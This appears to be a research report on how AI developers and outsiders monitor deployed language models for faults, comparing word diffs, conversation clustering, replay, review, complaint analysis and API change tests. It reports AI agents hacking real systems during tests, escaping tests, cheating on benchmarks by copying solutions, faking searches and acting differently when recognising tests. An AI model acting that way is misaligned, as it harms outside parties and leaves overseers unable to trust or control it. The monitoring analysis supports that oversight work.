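OpenAI could test its claim more fairly with a version of the monitor that nobody had adjusted using the July transcripts. It could mix those transcripts with ordinary runs of the same evaluation and have outside researchers record when the first real alert appeared and how many false alerts came before it. The researchers could then show staff the alerts in the same order, without revealing which were real, to see whether anyone would have stopped the run.

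### Late discoveries at other companies

Like OpenAI, Anthropic was late to report such incidents. Axios reports that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta also said their models had hacked real systems during tests before release. Anthropic disclosed its incidents on 30 July. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that they happened in misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, so the disclosure came at least three months after the earliest of those evaluations.

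The timing would fit a search of old records after the Hugging Face news, but a company can also discover an incident early and announce it late. To compare developers' monitoring, outsiders would need to know when the first unauthorised action happened, when the developer discovered and disclosed it, and which signal led to the discovery.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has collected 44 cases at major developers in which agents went against what users wanted, escaped from tests or made up results. METR has called on AI companies to keep systematic records of such incidents. For the worst ones, it wants independent researchers to lead or review the investigation, with permission to run the models and examine their training data.

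## Can monitoring find behaviour that nobody thought to measure?

A developer counts unauthorised messages between agents only after deciding that such messages matter. A fault that fits none of the developer's definitions goes uncounted, however common it is. There are at least five ways to search for such faults.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Word comparison | answers from two versions | words and phrases whose use has changed |
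| Grouping conversations | a large sample of conversations | titled groups of similar conversations |
| Replay | past conversations and a new model | the new model's answers, for checking before release |
| Open-ended review | a sample of conversations | descriptions of whatever went wrong |
| Grouping complaints | written complaints | groups of complaints about the same problem |

### Comparing words between versions

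Software can count how many answers contain each word or phrase under the old version and the new one, then list the largest changes. Suppose a developer takes 100,000 answers from each version, and a certain phrase appears in 40 of the old answers and 120 of the new ones. The difference of 80 has a standard error of

√(40 + 120) ≈ 12.6

so the rise is more than six times its usual chance variation. If the developer checks 50,000 phrases, some will change a lot by luck. But even if it divides a 5% false-alarm limit among all of them, a phrase has to rise by only about 4.8 standard errors to count, and this one does.

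Now suppose a grader scores every answer out of 100 and takes off 10 points for the phrase. The 80 extra answers lower the average by

80 × 10 ÷ 100,000 = 0.008 points

If scores typically vary by 15 points from answer to answer, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.067 points. That is eight times the drop, so the average score would look unchanged even though the phrase had become three times as common.

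Counting words takes almost no computing power, though someone has to read the resulting list. The method misses very rare phrases because their increases are hard to distinguish from chance. If a phrase appears in 12 answers instead of 4, its use has tripled, but the increase is only twice the variation expected by chance.

OpenAI counted words in this way after launching GPT-5.1 in November 2025. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that users had complained the model was overfamiliar, so staff looked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The count therefore confirmed something the researcher had already noticed, although a comparison of all words would probably have found it without the researcher's suggestion.

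After the launch of GPT-5.4, staff and users noticed still more of these creatures, and OpenAI broke the count down by setting. Answers in "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities, made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the goblins. A goblin was therefore about 78 times as common per answer there as elsewhere:

(0.667 ÷ 0.025) ÷ (0.333 ÷ 0.975) ≈ 78

This led staff to the cause. The training reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality also tended to favour answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins, and the habit had spread to answers outside that personality. Staff later found that mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also tics, but that most uses of "frog" were legitimate, a distinction they could not have made from a word count.

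Many changes in behaviour can't be found by searching for a particular word. To find these, a developer can have a model compare what the answers mean. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), researchers gave two models the same 1,000 messages from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Another model listed the differences between each pair of answers, and software grouped them into statements of the form "Model A does X more".

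### Grouping conversations by content

Anthropic's Clio groups conversations without requiring staff to read them (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024). A model summarises each conversation, usually by its topic or task, and leaves out private details. Software turns each summary into a list of numbers, giving similar summaries similar numbers, and uses these numbers to group the summaries. A model then gives each group a title and a description, and staff browse the groups on a map.

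Clio removes groups that contain too few conversations or accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such summaries, gives 50 chats as an example of the minimum. Another model then checks the descriptions for private information.

In 2024, processing 100,000 conversations with Clio cost about $49. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio assigned 94% to the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing.

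It found, for example, a large group of conversations, spread across many accounts, with requests for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but together they led staff to a network of automated accounts producing spam, which the company banned.

Clio also exposed gaps in Anthropic's safety filters. The filters flagged only 60% of conversations in a group requesting a novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and only 31% in a group of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. They also wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. These findings rely on a Claude model's judgement of which conversations were concerning, and a conversation the filters did not flag may still have ended in a refusal.

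The minimum group size hides rare faults. If the minimum is 50, a fault in 0.01% of conversations would produce about ten examples in a sample of 100,000, and Clio would remove them. For safety investigations, Anthropic drops the minimum and lets a few authorised staff trace results to accounts. Even then, Clio finds only patterns that recur across many conversations, and Tamkin and colleagues warn that it cannot prove a behaviour is absent.

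The published safety discoveries mostly concern what users asked for and how the filters responded. A developer looking for a change in the model would need summaries of the model's answers that record, for example, how the answers ended or what the model claimed to have done.

### Replaying past conversations on a new model

Developers can also search before a release. In a replay, they take conversations that people had with an earlier model and have the new one write the next answer. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe OpenAI's procedure:

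1. Pick users' messages at random from recent conversations, remove identifying details, and keep everything up to each message.
2. Have the new model answer each message.
3. Search the answers automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on OpenAI's list.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix a grading prompt for each kind, and estimate how common each will be after release.
5. After release, grade live answers in the same way and compare the results with the estimates.

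Real conversations have the advantage of not looking like tests. When the researchers asked a model to tell tests from ordinary use, it classified at least 98.9% of runs from standard evaluations as tests, but only 5.38% of live conversations and a similar share of replays. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test is therefore more likely to misbehave in a replay than in a standard evaluation.

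The team analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. It knew of only one significant new misbehaviour in ChatGPT during that time, which it called calculator hacking. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The team reports that its automatic search would have found this in a replay before the launch, but it ran that test after the launch. This is limited evidence that the method would find other faults, because the test was retrospective and the one fault it found was fairly common.

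Even after OpenAI had identified the fault, it could not accurately predict how often the fault would occur. The fault appeared in 11.0 of every 100,000 live answers from GPT-5.2. For GPT-5.4, the replay gave a rate of 1.7 per 100,000, but the live rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the replay software and the live product.

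Their other forecasts were mixed. Replays correctly predicted the direction of change 84% of the time when the live rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate on average than assuming no change.

The team also searched about 700,000 live GPT-5.4 conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. It assumed that its search would catch anything that appeared at least ten times. A fault with a true rate of 0.00286% would appear about 20 times in such a sample:

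700,000 × 0.0000286 ≈ 20

The chance that it appears fewer than ten times is about 0.5%. The result is therefore good evidence against new faults more common than that, provided the search catches every fault that appears at least ten times. This is hard to check for faults that nobody has described yet. A replay is also unlikely to include very rare, serious failures. If one conversation in 10 million goes badly wrong, a replay of one million has only about a 10% chance of including one.

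Replays take much more computation than counting words, because the new model has to generate every answer again. If OpenAI used a separate grader for each of its 20 categories of misbehaviour, 100,000 replays would need two million grades.

Agents are particularly hard to replay, because the result of a command depends on files and services that may have changed since. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the replay is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore had another model imitate the tools, with aids such as a copy of the original code and records of earlier tool results. A model judge was then shown a real run and a simulated one and asked to pick the real one. It picked the simulated run 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would give. When the simulation lacked the aids, the judge picked it only 11.6% of the time.

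A simpler simulation can still catch basic faults. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports that the bank Nubank can simulate 100 runs of its customer-service agents in under ten minutes. The simulations exposed a server setup that lacked the software for reading the model's tool requests. But Nubank used imitations of every tool that could change data, so it did not learn what the agents would have done to real accounts.

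### Reviewing conversations without a list of faults

In an open-ended review, people or models read conversations and describe whatever seems wrong. People can read only a small sample, but OpenAI uses models to review far more. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) explains how these models narrow the search. They look for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, then assess whether ChatGPT caused this. They quote their evidence, and software groups similar cases. Conversations with a worsening mood were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's Model Spec.

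Some of the faults would be hard to see in a single answer. In one conversation, ChatGPT ended eight turns in a row by asking for permission to continue when it could have taken the next step. In another, a user made an ambiguous request for a spreadsheet program that would delete certain data, and ChatGPT wrote code that deleted entire rows without making a backup. The reviewer could recognise the mistake because the user later reported that all the data had gone.

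This kind of review needs a capable model to read whole conversations, so it is probably expensive. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5 was better than the older o3 at finding real faults without raising false alarms, and o3 was better than o1.

A search that starts from unhappy users tends to miss faults that users like. ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025, which OpenAI's staff had discussed but not measured, probably pleased many users.

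Model reviewers can also overlook a fault in the material they are shown. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) showed Claude Opus 4.6 a case in which a coding agent had looked up the official solution in a project's saved history. Claude called this "a routine investigation step". It recognised the cheating only after they gave it a report describing the trick.

### Grouping complaints

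Complaints can reveal faults that a developer never defined, but only after users have noticed something. Software filters out messages that don't report a fault, groups the rest by wording, and ranks the groups by size so that staff can investigate the largest.

The filter matters because many feedback messages don't report faults, and it can miss some that do. Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Can User Feedback Help Issue Detection?*, studied all 50,378,766 feedback messages that users sent to six services of the Chinese app WeChat in one year. Depending on the service, only 11% to 67% of the messages reported a fault. The others included questions, suggestions and complaints unrelated to the app. The researchers manually read 10,000 messages to build their filter, which found 86% of the genuine reports in a test.

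Ranking faults by the number of user reports can place a serious fault below a minor one. Jiang and colleagues examined 509 known faults that had user reports. The more severe ones generally drew more reports, but one fault in the second-highest of five severity levels drew only 15, while one in the lowest drew 10,500. Angry language and long messages did not reliably indicate a severe fault either.

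WeChat's faults were mostly ordinary software problems, which people can describe easily ("the app crashes when I send a video"). A change in a chatbot's manner is harder to describe. OpenAI's search for verbal tics began with users' complaints that the chatbot was overfamiliar, and grouping those messages by wording might not have revealed its habit of mentioning goblins.

### General measures in long conversations

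A developer could try to avoid this searching by monitoring general qualities that should get worse whatever the fault is. For example, software can check whether a model contradicts itself or gives the same answer when asked again, and neither check requires knowing the right answer. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested whether such measures give warning when a model becomes less accurate over a long conversation.

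In his first experiment, Şenol gave three models 48 maths problems from Lost in Conversation, an existing test that splits each problem into pieces. The user revealed one piece per message, over four to nine messages. The models saw either the whole conversation or only the user's messages. GPT-4o-mini solved 43 problems when it saw only the user's messages and 33 when it also saw its own earlier replies. Mistral-7B solved 17 and 3 respectively. Llama-4 Scout solved 46 and 41, a difference that could be chance. None of the general measures, taken before the final message, had a detectable link with failure.

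The second experiment used 100-turn conversations. In each turn, the user reported events, such as a delivery to a warehouse, and asked about the current state. A program calculated the correct answer. Şenol ran 30 conversations with each of GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B, after adjusting the difficulty to suit each model. For comparison, he also ran them with a correct summary of the current state in place of the earlier conversation.

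With the full conversation, all three models answered about 60% of questions correctly in the first five turns and about 10% after turn 20. Harder questions were not the main cause. In conversations where the questions stayed easy throughout, the models got 10% to 14% right from turn 21 onwards, against 82% to 86% with the summary. The general measures for GPT-4o-mini changed far less than its accuracy:

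| Measure | Early turns | Late turns |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Consistency (repeated attempts give the same answer) | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Coherence (each step of reasoning fits the one before) | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Stability (repeated attempts use similar wording) | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Consistency fell slowly, and mostly after accuracy had collapsed, while stability rose. This can happen when a model keeps calculating from a mistake. If it wrongly notes that a warehouse received 14 crates instead of 40 and continues from 14, its answers will agree with one another but every total will be wrong.

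Şenol set three tests for an early warning, and no measure passed any of them. One test was to warn of the initial collapse, which the measures failed because accuracy began to fall immediately, before a monitor could establish a baseline.

Şenol also tested whether planned changes in difficulty could be detected within 33 turns, without too many alarms when nothing had changed. This test used the conversations with summaries, because accuracy did not collapse in them. With Gemma, an alert based on coherence went off in 16 of 18 changed conversations, but also in 3 of 12 unchanged ones. With Llama, it went off in 11 of 18 changed conversations and 6 of 12 unchanged ones.

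The remaining test was whether monitoring coherence would raise an alarm before monitoring accuracy did, and with more than one model. In a later analysis with a different detector, among conversations where both alarms went off, the coherence alarm came first in three of five with GPT-4o-mini, neither of two with Llama, and one of seven with Gemma.

A single conversation also contains too little data. Suppose a monitor could see whether each answer was right and averaged the last 20. If accuracy is normally 80%, the smallest drop that one check would detect 80% of the time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, is about

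(1.645 × 0.40 + 0.842 × 0.50) ÷ √20 ≈ 0.24

or 24 percentage points. Averaging across 18 conversations at the same turn would reduce this to about 5 points. However, more data cannot rescue a measure that stays level or rises while the answers get worse.

The size of the collapse probably does not generalize to the strongest current models. Şenol used small or older models, and a newer one, Gemma 4 31B, did too well on even the hardest questions for his test to be informative. The tasks were also narrow, since they all had exact answers. Only GPT-4o-mini had complete data for consistency and stability. Developers could also try signals he did not test, such as whether a model's answer to the same question changes when a clean summary replaces the full conversation. But the weakness of the measures he did test should apply more widely, because a model of any size can repeat a wrong answer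 consistently.

### Too many oddities to investigate

An open-ended search can also find more than staff have time to investigate. Two versions of a model will differ in hundreds of small ways, most of them harmless, and staff who investigate quirks like the goblins have less time for faults that hurt people. OpenAI made roughly this judgement in November 2025, when it saw the 175% rise and did not find it especially alarming.

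The judgement was reasonable if only the harm from mentioning goblins mattered, but the habit was also evidence of a misdirected reward, which stayed in place. OpenAI began training GPT-5.5 before staff traced the cause, and later had to add an instruction to Codex to suppress mentions of the creatures. A harmless oddity can therefore be worth investigating if it keeps growing from one model to the next.

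Developers can discard many oddities automatically. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a method that splits the test prompts into two sets. One model reads about 20 pairs of answers from the first set and proposes a difference between the two versions that wrote them. Another model, which isn't told which version wrote which answer, scores how well each answer from the second set fits the proposed difference. If both versions' answers get similar scores, the difference was probably a fluke.

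This leaves differences that are real but unimportant, and people still have to sort those. Software can help them decide what to review first. Hodoscope, a tool built by Zhong and colleagues, groups similar agent actions and highlights those that one model performs much more often than others. In one of their tests, reviewers following its order would reach the first case of cheating after about four actions, compared with 91 in random order. In another test, the figures were one and six.

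Hodoscope also led them to an unreported flaw in Commit0, a test in which agents rewrite code removed from a project. The original code was still in the project's history, and some agents copied it. After the test's maintainers prevented this, the score of one model, MiniMax-M2.5, fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. The researchers spent less than ten minutes reviewing actions for each of their discoveries, though tracing a cause, as OpenAI did with the goblins, takes much longer. The method also relies on differences between groups, so the copying would not have stood out if every model had done it equally often.

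A developer can turn the few findings that matter into named metrics, so nobody has to discover them again. When Zhong and colleagues added examples found by Hodoscope to the instructions of weaker model judges, the judges got better at telling cheating from honest work. The largest gain was 6.5 points, on a scale where 50 is random guessing and 100 is perfect.

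## Who notices first, the developer's monitors or other people?

At Microsoft, people reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services between June 2020 and February 2024, and automated monitors reported the rest. In the company's other cloud services, people reported only 13.7%. Chen and colleagues took these figures from Microsoft's internal incident database. Monitors weren't first to catch the incidents that people reported, but those people include engineers as well as customers, so the figures don't measure how often outsiders noticed first.

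### Microsoft's record from 2020 to 2024

The researchers collected hundreds of thousands of generative AI incidents that engineers had mitigated or resolved. They included an incident if it came from a service such as Azure OpenAI or had a word such as "GPT" or "LLM" in its title. For comparison, they collected the same number of incidents from other services. They studied symptoms, causes and repairs in a smaller set of severe incidents that had a detailed account of the cause, leaving out false alarms.

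Two of the researchers labelled this smaller set by hand. They built their categories on 40% of it, checked them on another 20%, and measured their agreement on the remaining 40%. Corrected for chance, their agreement was between 0.89 and 0.93, where 1 is perfect. These scores are probably slightly too high, because the researchers did several rounds of labelling and kept the best one. Because of company policy, the paper gives percentages instead of the actual numbers and measures time in unspecified "units".

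| | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people reported | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among monitors' reports | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| False alarms among people's reports | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| Different monitors per 100 incidents that monitors reported | 25.9 | 74.4 |
| Average time to mitigate | 1.12 units | 0.65 units |

Removing the false alarms barely changes the first row. Of 1,000 generative AI incidents, monitors would report 617, about 68 of them false, and people would report 383, about 25 of them false. That leaves about 907 real incidents, of which people would report about 358, or 39%.

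Microsoft's generative AI monitors missed more incidents, leaving people to report them, and raised more false alarms than the monitors for its other services, so changing the alert thresholds alone would probably not have closed the gap. Chen and colleagues note that engineers had adapted many of the monitors from other kinds of service, and that 45.9% of the generative AI services were still in development or preview.

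Wrong answers explain only part of the gap. Users often reported them, but they were the main symptom in only 14.5% of the severe incidents. If that share was typical, people must also have reported many ordinary failures that software can measure, such as slow responses and failed deployments.

Incidents took about 1.7 times as long to mitigate in generative AI services as in other services. (Chen and colleagues report a ratio of 1.83, but the ratio of their averages is 1.72.) Engineers mitigated incidents faster when a monitor had reported them, partly because the monitor's ticket often included a link to a troubleshooting guide. Monitors may also have caught the more familiar faults, which would have been easier to fix anyway.

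Rollback ended 15.2% of the severe generative AI incidents. Engineers restored earlier code or software libraries in 8.9% of incidents and undid a settings change in 6.3%. Improvised fixes, such as blocking one abusive user, ended 22.4%, and 19.7% ended without intervention. Rollback can fix only incidents that a change caused, so 15.2% understates how often engineers chose it when it was available.

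### What newer figures show

These figures are out of date, since the services and their monitors have changed since February 2024. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025) examined all 156 high-severity incidents from April to June 2025 on a Microsoft platform that runs AI models. Alerts caught 115 of them (74%) before customers reported them.

The other 26% can't be compared directly with the earlier 38.3%, so the lower figure doesn't show that monitors improved. The 38.3% covers incidents of every severity across many services, while the 26% covers only severe incidents on one platform.

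The later study also has little to do with bad answers. It lists an HTTP error code, the number a server returns when a request fails, for each of the 156 incidents. It includes malformed speech output only because that output caused errors in the software that received it. The 74% therefore measures how well monitors caught a broken service, and is weak evidence of how well they would catch bad behaviour.

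Even when a service was broken, alerts sometimes came late because an endpoint had little traffic or a threshold was too lenient. A quarter of incidents took more than about 32 hours to mitigate in April and 49 hours in May. Engineers watched without intervening in 48% of cases and made an urgent change to code or settings in 28%. Those changes may have included rollbacks, which Ranganathan and colleagues don't count separately.

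### Who noticed the published cases

In the table below, the last column counts from the onset until the developer reversed the change, deployed a fix or stopped the agents.

| Case | Onset | First signal that led to action | Who noticed | Days to reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's flattering update | 24 April 2025 | user feedback and internal signals, after some testers had found it slightly off before launch | users and staff | 5 |
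| Claude: misrouted requests | 5 August 2025 | complaints about worse answers | users | 30, or 44 for the last servers |
| Claude: corrupted output | 25 August 2025 | complaints about worse answers | users | 3 on Opus, 8 on Sonnet 4 |
| Claude: most probable token dropped | 25 or 26 August 2025 | complaints about worse answers | users | 17 or 18 |
| Codex: deleted settings | 1 October 2025 | unusually slow calculations | one user | 100 |
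| Claude Code: lower reasoning effort | 4 March 2026 | complaints about worse answers | users | 34 |
| Claude Code: erased reasoning | 26 March 2026 | complaints about forgetfulness | users | 15 |
| Claude Code: length limit | 16 April 2026 | a broader evaluation during an investigation of complaints | staff, prompted by users | 4 |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | unusual account activity at OpenAI, after Hugging Face had detected the attack | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 8 |
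| OpenAI's agent on the live internet | 20 September 2026 | an alert within 15 minutes | OpenAI's monitor | about 3 hours |

A developer's monitor was clearly first only in the last case, which happened during training rather than in a released product. But the ten rows are not independent tests, because just two investigations uncovered all six Claude faults. The delays also include time lost after someone had noticed. For example, users began complaining about Claude in early August 2025, but Anthropic didn't open its investigation until late that month.

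The Hugging Face case is harder to classify, because OpenAI's own tools had raised alerts in June and early July but staff misread them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructs the events from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. On 16 July, when Hugging Face announced the attack, OpenAI contacted the company to ask whether it was affected. Four days later, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel stolen credentials that OpenAI had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attackers had used them, and OpenAI then realised that the attackers were its own agents.

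The delay in this case also depends on the starting point. The table counts from the first confirmed data theft, but Willison dates the first attempt by an agent to attack OpenAI's internal software store to 8 May, 72 days before staff stopped the agents.

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had a different kind of incident, involving a modified system prompt. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* counts three such cases in 2025, including those of May and July, that reached people using Grok on the social network X. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

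An employee who changes a live prompt without permission is unlikely to run the usual tests first. The developer could catch such a change with software that compares the live prompt with the approved one every few minutes. This doesn't require evaluating the model's answers, but the employee must not be able to change or disable the software.

### How outsiders test for a change

Outsiders can also test for changes by repeatedly sending the same inputs to a model's API, the interface through which other software uses it, and checking whether the output has changed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces a cheap way to do this that needs only the first word or word fragment of each answer.

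Their method relies on near-ties. At temperature zero, the setting with the least randomness, a model should always choose the most probable next token. For a few inputs, two tokens are so nearly tied that tiny rounding differences decide between them, so the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. Even a small change to the model can break the tie. The test has three steps:

1. Send many short inputs three times each, and keep five that get more than one answer.
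2. Send each of the five 50 times, and record how often each token comes up.
3. Once a day, send each of the five three more times, and compare the new answers with the record.

Suppose each of two tied tokens comes up half the time. If nothing has changed, the chance that three new answers agree is

2 × (1/2)³ = 1/4

and the chance that this happens for all five inputs is

(1/4)⁵ ≈ 0.001

If all five inputs suddenly produce only one token each, the model has probably changed. But Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days, and in about 1,200 checks, chance alone would produce about one such result. So they counted a change only if the readings stayed on one side of a threshold for at least four days and then on the other side for at least four.

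Laboratory tests measured how well the method could tell nine open models from slightly changed versions of them. Given one of each, it would rank the changed model as more suspicious about 90% of the time, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. At the same cost, the next-best method that reads only output would do so 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

On the live endpoints, Chauvin and colleagues detected eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model. Two others may be related to a similar notice. The other five are unconfirmed, so it's unclear how many of the eight were real. Most of the endpoints were cheap, so this is weak evidence of how often the most expensive models change.

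The token-probability checks in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* cost even less, about $0.14 a year if run hourly, because they send only the letter "x". But only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return those probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI began rejecting requests for fewer than 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter. An outside test can stop working or become more expensive when a provider changes a rule.

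These tests would struggle to detect a fault that affects few requests. When Anthropic's routing fault affected only 0.8% of requests, a tester who sent 15 requests a day would have had about an 11% chance of reaching a wrong server at least once that day. The tests would also miss faults in a product built on the API, such as those in Claude Code in 2026, or a prompt change that xAI made only for users of X.

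### Comparing providers and status pages

Several companies often serve the same model, so an outsider can check one against another. During the worst hour of Anthropic's routing fault, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers, while on Google's cloud the share stayed below 0.0004%. If the wrong servers lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points, Anthropic's answers would have been 3.2 points less accurate than those from Google's cloud. To detect this, an outsider would have needed to send about 600 questions to both services within that hour, assuming that one service was right and the other wrong on 10% of the questions.

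An outsider can run a genuine copy of an open model and compare its answers with a provider's. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents a test of this kind. In one experiment, the provider secretly answers some requests with a compressed version of Google's Gemma-2-9b-it, which would be cheaper to run. According to the paper, a dishonest provider could recognise unusual test questions and send only those to the genuine model. The approach requires a copy of the model, so nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI can use it on their closed models.

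Other researchers study the incident reports that companies post on their status pages. *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Information Extraction and Analysis from Cloud Incident Reports* (2026) explores how language models could turn such reports into data that is easier to compare. These studies can cover many companies, but they depend on what each company noticed and decided to post. Anthropic's status entry on Claude's poor answers dates from September 2025, although the first fault began on 5 August. A researcher who used the entry's date as the start of the incident would have missed about a month of it.

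Outsiders who detect a change may still be unable to tell which version they are using. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine developers that offer their own models and seven companies that host other companies' models. All nine developers use dated or numbered model names, but only two publish a central list of which version each general name currently stands for. DeepSeek, for example, has kept the name `deepseek-chat` since May 2024 while changing the model behind it several times.

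None of the nine lets an outsider confirm that the model answering a request is the one described in its safety evaluation. None discloses which route a request took, so an outsider could not have grouped Claude's answers by server pool. Abraham and Bucknall also found that six of the nine have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or competitive use, which may discourage outside tests. One person did the scoring, and the second author then checked whether the evidence supported each score.

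### Which incidents get a public review

Companies choose which incidents to explain. Anthropic wrote in its 2025 review that it doesn't usually share this much technical detail, but the scope and complexity of the faults justified an exception. A developer has much less reason to publish a review of a fault that a monitor caught in ten minutes, before any user noticed.

Selective publication can make monitors look much worse than they are. Suppose a developer has 100 faults in a year. Monitors catch 80 first, and people catch the other 20. The developer publishes reviews of one fault from the first group and five from the second. People were first in five of the six published cases, or 83%, but in only 20% of all the faults.

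Microsoft's internal records avoid much of this problem because they include incidents that never became public, but they contain only faults that someone noticed. If a model gives slightly worse advice for six months and nobody complains, it appears in neither the database nor a public review. Monitors could therefore miss a larger share of behavioural faults than any of these sources can show.

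### Would another metric really have caught the fault?

Reviews often identify a signal that could have revealed the fault earlier. In its account of ChatGPT's flattering update, OpenAI writes that the testers' impressions were "hinting at something important". It doesn't say how often testers had similar doubts about versions that turned out to be fine. If, for example, they had found seven of the last 20 versions slightly off and only one of the seven was bad, holding back all seven would have stopped one bad release and delayed six good ones. That might be worthwhile, but OpenAI would need the actual numbers to decide.

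The same applies to metrics that might have exposed Claude's faults, such as the number of short requests reaching long-document servers or repeated cache misses in resumed sessions. Both are plausible signals given how the faults worked, but nobody has published how often either number jumps for a harmless reason.

A metric is less convincing as evidence of an ignored warning if staff found it by searching through many charts after the incident, because a few charts will look unusual in any week by chance.

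A fairer test needs both faulty and working examples. Chauvin and colleagues could measure false alarms in the laboratory because they knew which models they had changed. Developers can similarly add a deliberate fault to a test copy of their system. Anthropic says it has developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken versions of its software, but its review doesn't include rates of missed faults or false alarms.

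Developers can also run a proposed alert on old records. Suppose it would have gone off on 12 days in the past year, one of them during a known incident. Staff should investigate the other 11 before calling them false alarms, because some may be faults that nobody reported.
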